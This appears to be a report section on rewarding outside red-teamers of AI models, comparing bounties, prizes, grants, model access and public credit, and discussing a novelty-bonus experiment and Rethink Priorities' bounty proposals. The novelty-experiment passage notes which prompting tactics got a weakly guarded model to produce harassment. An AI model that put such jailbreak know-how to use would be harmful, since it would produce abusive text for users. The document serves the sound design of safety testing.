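A developer that loosens its secrecy rules still has to decide how to reward testers. It can pay them for the flaws they find, for winning a contest or for the hours they work. It can also give them money with no conditions, or offer model access and public thanks instead of cash. Payment is most likely to reduce unpaid work if the developer chooses the task, rewards only the first person to finish, fills testers' free hours with paid work or keeps the results private.

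### Six forms compared

Bounties specify the task and usually pay only the first person to find a flaw. It is also hard to know how much to offer. At DEF CON in 2024, the organisers raised the main bounty tenfold, to $500, after half a day of judging, according to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*. A company that initially offers too little risks the harm that very small payments seemed to do in *Pay Enough*.

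A winner-takes-all prize leaves even more people unpaid, but many enjoy the challenge. In a large laboratory experiment reported in *Incentivizing Creativity* (2016), tournaments substantially increased creative output, and there was no evidence that they crowded out intrinsic motivation. Splitting the same money into more prizes should bring more ideas from each person, but *The Creativity Contest* found that those ideas were less novel and that people put in less effort on average. One large prize therefore suits a company looking for a universal jailbreak, while a company surveying everyday failures would do better with many small prizes.

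An hourly contract puts people under less pressure than a bounty does to produce a particular result. It reduces unpaid work mainly by taking up time. An unrestricted grant also pays for the tester's time, but the tester chooses the subject and can publish. The risk is that recipients will do no more than before. In *Incentivizing Creativity*, gifts of extra pay had no effect on output, apparently because people doing creative work can't be sure that more effort will produce a better idea. A grant that lets someone leave an unrelated job could still have a large effect that wouldn't show up in a short laboratory session.

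Free model access is worth most to people who already want to test, and nothing to people who only want money. It should therefore increase volunteer work on the developer's model, though some of that work may replace work on other models.

| Form | Motive it mainly affects | Main risk to unpaid work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty | Fun and curiosity | Testing feels like a job, and others have fewer flaws left to find | Many laboratory studies and the Python comparison, but nothing on AI volunteers |
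| Winner-takes-all prize | Challenge and reputation | Time moves to the contest, and losers may give up | Laboratory studies of output, but little on what losers do next |
| Hourly contract | Career hopes | Fewer free hours and more secret findings | Published contract terms, but no count of lost hours |
| Unrestricted grant | Scientific interest and belief in openness | Resentment over who receives it | Mixed results from GitHub, and the dispute at Debian |
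| Free model access | Curiosity and scientific interest | Work moves away from other developers' models | Almost none |
| Public credit | Reputation and belonging | People left out may feel slighted | One large randomised experiment, on Wikipedia |

An opinion article in Fast Company Middle East argues that red teaming should be public and paid. Grants, access and credit fit that aim easily, but bounties and contracts fit it only if the company lets testers publish their findings.

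### Paying testers for novelty

Testers who work separately often try the same attacks. Walter (2026), in *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems*, reports two experiments, run with Dominik Rehse and Sebastian Valet, on whether a bonus for novelty would lead them to try different attacks. They registered their hypotheses in advance and expected the bonus to help.

In April and July 2025, researchers recruited 1,075 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant had three chats with a small, loosely guarded language model and tried to make it produce harassing text. Software scored every answer for harassment from 0 to 1 and showed participants the score immediately. The control group's bonus depended only on the most harassing answer in each chat. The other group's bonus depended on harassment multiplied by novelty, which measured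 how much an answer differed in meaning from the most similar answer the group had already obtained in other chats.

Multiplying by novelty also changes how much people earn, so the two experiments used different scales. Suppose an answer scores 0.8 for harassment and is halfway up the novelty scale. It would have earned 0.4 of the full bonus in April, when novelty ran from 0 to 1, and 1.2 times the full bonus in July, when novelty ran from 1 to 2. The control group would have earned 0.8 of the full bonus for it both times.

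The novelty bonus backfired in both experiments. In April, average harassment was 0.160 with the bonus and 0.222 without it. In July, it was 0.187 with the bonus and 0.241 without it. Novelty hardly differed between the groups, so the combined score fell by about a fifth. The fall in harassment is well established, but the evidence for the fall in the combined score is borderline. If the bonus made no difference, a gap in the combined score at least that large, in either direction, would appear about 5% of the time in April and 7% in July.

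Low pay doesn't explain the result. In July, the novelty group could earn more than the control group for the same answer and sent about as many messages, but still did worse. Walter and his co-authors think people struggled to pursue two goals at once. People could also see from the novelty score that an idea was stale, but not where to look next.

Among answers above a minimum level of harassment, those from the novelty group were usually more novel. Walter and his co-authors therefore advise organisers to set a quality threshold before rewarding novelty. This evidence is weaker than the main result because it compares only the successful answers from two groups that succeeded at different rates.

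*Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025), an early draft of the study, found that the novelty group achieved a higher combined score per pound of bonus in April, but a lower one in July. April's formula paid less for almost any answer, so a company that looked only at cost could have preferred the scheme that produced worse results.

Rewards for originality can work in easier tasks. *Incentives shape how humans co-create with generative AI* found that people who wrote with an AI model's help produced a more varied collection of texts when they were rewarded for originality than when rewarded for quality alone. A writer can always make a text stranger, whereas many of Walter's participants could hardly get the model to produce any harassment. They often used hate speech themselves, which worked poorly. Asking the model for more examples or nastier versions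 worked much better, so a page of advice might have helped more than a bonus.

These experiments show that a badly designed payment can make testing worse even if nobody loses interest. A company that saw valid reports fall after it introduced a complicated bounty could easily mistake this effect for motivational crowding out. The experiments don't show whether payment weakens motives, because every participant was paid and nobody measured what they did afterwards.

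### Awards without money

Many newcomers to Wikipedia soon leave. In *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, Gallus (2017) tested whether public thanks would keep them editing. Gallus and a group of respected editors set up a monthly award on the German-language Wikipedia. Each month from September 2012 to July 2013, Gallus screened out vandals and advertisers, then randomly chose 150 of the remaining newcomers. Each received a picture of an edelweiss on their discussion page and had their pseudonym listed on the award's official page. The award carried no money, and most recipients had probably never heard of it.

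In the month after the award, 42% of the 1,617 recipients made at least one edit, compared with 35% of 2,390 similar newcomers who had received nothing. Some recipients only wrote to say thank you, but when Gallus excluded those messages, the gap was still five percentage points. The effect lasted for about a year. In the fourth quarter after the award, 26% of recipients and 23% of the others were active, and by the fifth the difference was no longer statistically significant. Recipients were also more likely to help with discussion and organisation, which many editors find tedious.

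This is stronger evidence than any study of grants or model access, but it is only one experiment. Gallus calculates that someone who thought such awards had a 10% chance of working should raise that estimate to 69% after seeing the result, and should become more confident only after other researchers replicate it.

Gallus did not measure how the award affected people who were passed over, and expected the effect to be negligible because they didn't know about it. An AI company's testers would know about its awards, so if it thanked ten people by name each month, an eleventh who had sent a good report might feel worse than if it had thanked nobody. Awards also lose their value if everyone gets one. Even so, a company could test them for little money, and could publicly thank a tester even when it has to keep the finding secret.

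### Letting testers give the money away

An option to donate the payment to charity lets people report a flaw without appearing to do it for money. Google has long offered bug hunters this option, and it usually doubles the donation. Google says it paid $8.7 million in bounties in 2021 and that researchers gave a little over $300,000 of that, or about 3%, to charity.

That share is far lower than among the Swedish women who agreed to a health examination, most of whom gave their 50 kronor away. Bug hunters are often trying to earn money, and a $5,000 bounty is much harder to give up than $7. But the option to donate could be worthwhile even if few people use it, if some of those who do would not have reported a flaw for cash. Google's total doesn't show whether its donors would have reported their flaws anyway. The option also doesn't help with a tester like Pliny, who wanted published data.

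### The Rethink Priorities proposals

Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties*, which Patrick Levermore wrote in the first half of 2023 for the research group of that name, was an early attempt to design such programmes. It recommends trying three kinds, in this order:

| Design | Who takes part | Largest prize | Expected cost, excluding staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent body defines dangerous capabilities and pays anyone who shows that a model has one | Public | $1 million | $500,000 |
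| A developer's panel rewards examples of behaviour that the developer tried to prevent | Public | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| About 20 vetted testers spend a week on a private system under an NDA | Invited | $100,000 | $260,000 |

Levermore worried that testers might wait a long time to see any result, because flaws in a model are hard to fix. Levermore also worried that testers could leak secrets or, as models improve, produce something dangerous during a test. Levermore therefore supported trials but not yet permanent programmes, and wanted organisers to review the risks every year.

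The only earlier contest of this kind for a chatbot was in 2022, when OpenAI offered 20 prizes of $500 in model credits for feedback on ChatGPT. It received 1,500 entries, at a cost of about $7 each. One researcher told Levermore that the entries contained no valuable new insights, and blamed mistakes in the contest's design. Rethink Priorities recommends that organisers offer leaderboards, feedback and a community as well as prizes, noting that fewer than 1% of HackerOne's registered accounts had ever earned a cash prize.

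The study considers one effect on unpaid work, which is that people who now post jailbreaks on Twitter may submit them privately instead. Policymakers would then see fewer examples of AI going wrong. As a remedy, the study recommends that organisers promise in advance to publish every submission that is safe to release. It doesn't discuss whether prizes could make testers enjoy the work less.

Levermore indirectly addresses crowding out by saying that small prizes would mainly attract "people who would do this anyway for fun". Levermore doesn't treat this as a problem, although the developer could lose these people's unpaid work when the contest ends.

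### Two ways to spend $500,000

Suppose a developer has $500,000 a year for outside testing, and volunteers already find and publish 40 useful flaws a year. The developer sets aside $60,000 for staff to check reports. These figures are invented.

Under the first plan, it spends $400,000 on prizes and $40,000 on two research grants. Under the second, it spends $80,000 on prizes and $360,000 on grants and access, which pays for 12 grants of $20,000 and $2,000 in model credits for each of 60 researchers. Assume that:

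- $10,000 in prizes brings in one finding, and a quarter of these findings become public;
- $20,000 in grants and access brings in one extra finding, which always becomes public;
- for every four findings that win a prize, volunteers make one fewer, because some of them have switched to the prize topics.

| Findings a year | No payments | Mostly prizes | Mostly grants and access |
|---|---|---|---|
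| Unpaid | 40 | 30 | 38 |
| From prizes | 0 | 40 | 8 |
| From grants and access | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| Total | 40 | 72 | 64 |
| Published | 40 | 42 | 58 |

The developer learns of more flaws if it spends mostly on prizes, but the public gains almost nothing. The prize money goes to a few skilled testers, and everyone who tries and fails gets nothing. Some of those people may stop testing. If eight more unpaid findings are lost as a result, the prize plan no longer leads even in total findings.

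Grants could drive people away too. Applicants who were turned down might resent the winners, as some Debian developers did. But even if those applicants made eight fewer findings, the grant plan would still publish 50 findings. It would still publish more if grants were only half as productive as assumed.

The publication terms matter more than either of these risks. If the developer let prize winners publish more than three quarters of their findings, the prize plan would be better for the public as well.

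### How a company could measure the effect

A company that wants to know whether its payments reduce unpaid work has to start measuring that work before it announces the payments. For at least six months, it should record who sends unpaid reports, how many are valid and how long each person waits for an answer. It also needs a sample of public posts and papers, because many hobbyists never report anything to the company.

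The company could then introduce the bounty to one product at a time. If it had a chatbot, a coding agent, an image generator and a voice assistant, it could draw lots for the order and add one every six months, using the products still waiting as a comparison. Wang and colleagues could not make this comparison because Google raised its rewards on a single date. The company should keep its safeguards, response times and publication rules the same throughout, or it will face the same problem as curl, where better tools arrived just as the bounty ended.

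Volunteers can move between products, however. If they leave the image generator to earn money on the chatbot, the bounty will seem to have attracted new work when it has only moved existing work. The company can detect this by tracking individuals across its products. If volunteers hear about the bounty and lose interest in every product, unpaid reports will fall for all of them, and comparing the products won't reveal the harm. To detect that, the company needs figures from a similar developer that doesn't pay testers.

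A company should track everyone who sent reports before payment began, including those who never join the bounty. Suppose it has a chatbot with a bounty and a voice assistant without one, and each had 100 such people. A year after the bounty starts, 40 of the chatbot's 100 still send unpaid reports, compared with 70 of the voice assistant's. The company then closes the bounty. If six months later the numbers are 65 for the chatbot and 67 for the voice assistant, the chatbot's testers had probably just moved their effort to paid work. If they are 40 and 67, the decline has outlasted the bounty, and the company should ask the people who stopped why they did. Some may be saving their findings for the next bounty, so the company should announce clearly whether there will be one.

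The hardest problem is sample size. With 100 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points. To reduce that to five points, the company would need about 700 people in each group, and few developers are likely to have that many regular unpaid reporters for one product. Several developers could pool their records, ideally with an outside researcher who publishes the plan before the first payment and reports the results whatever they are.
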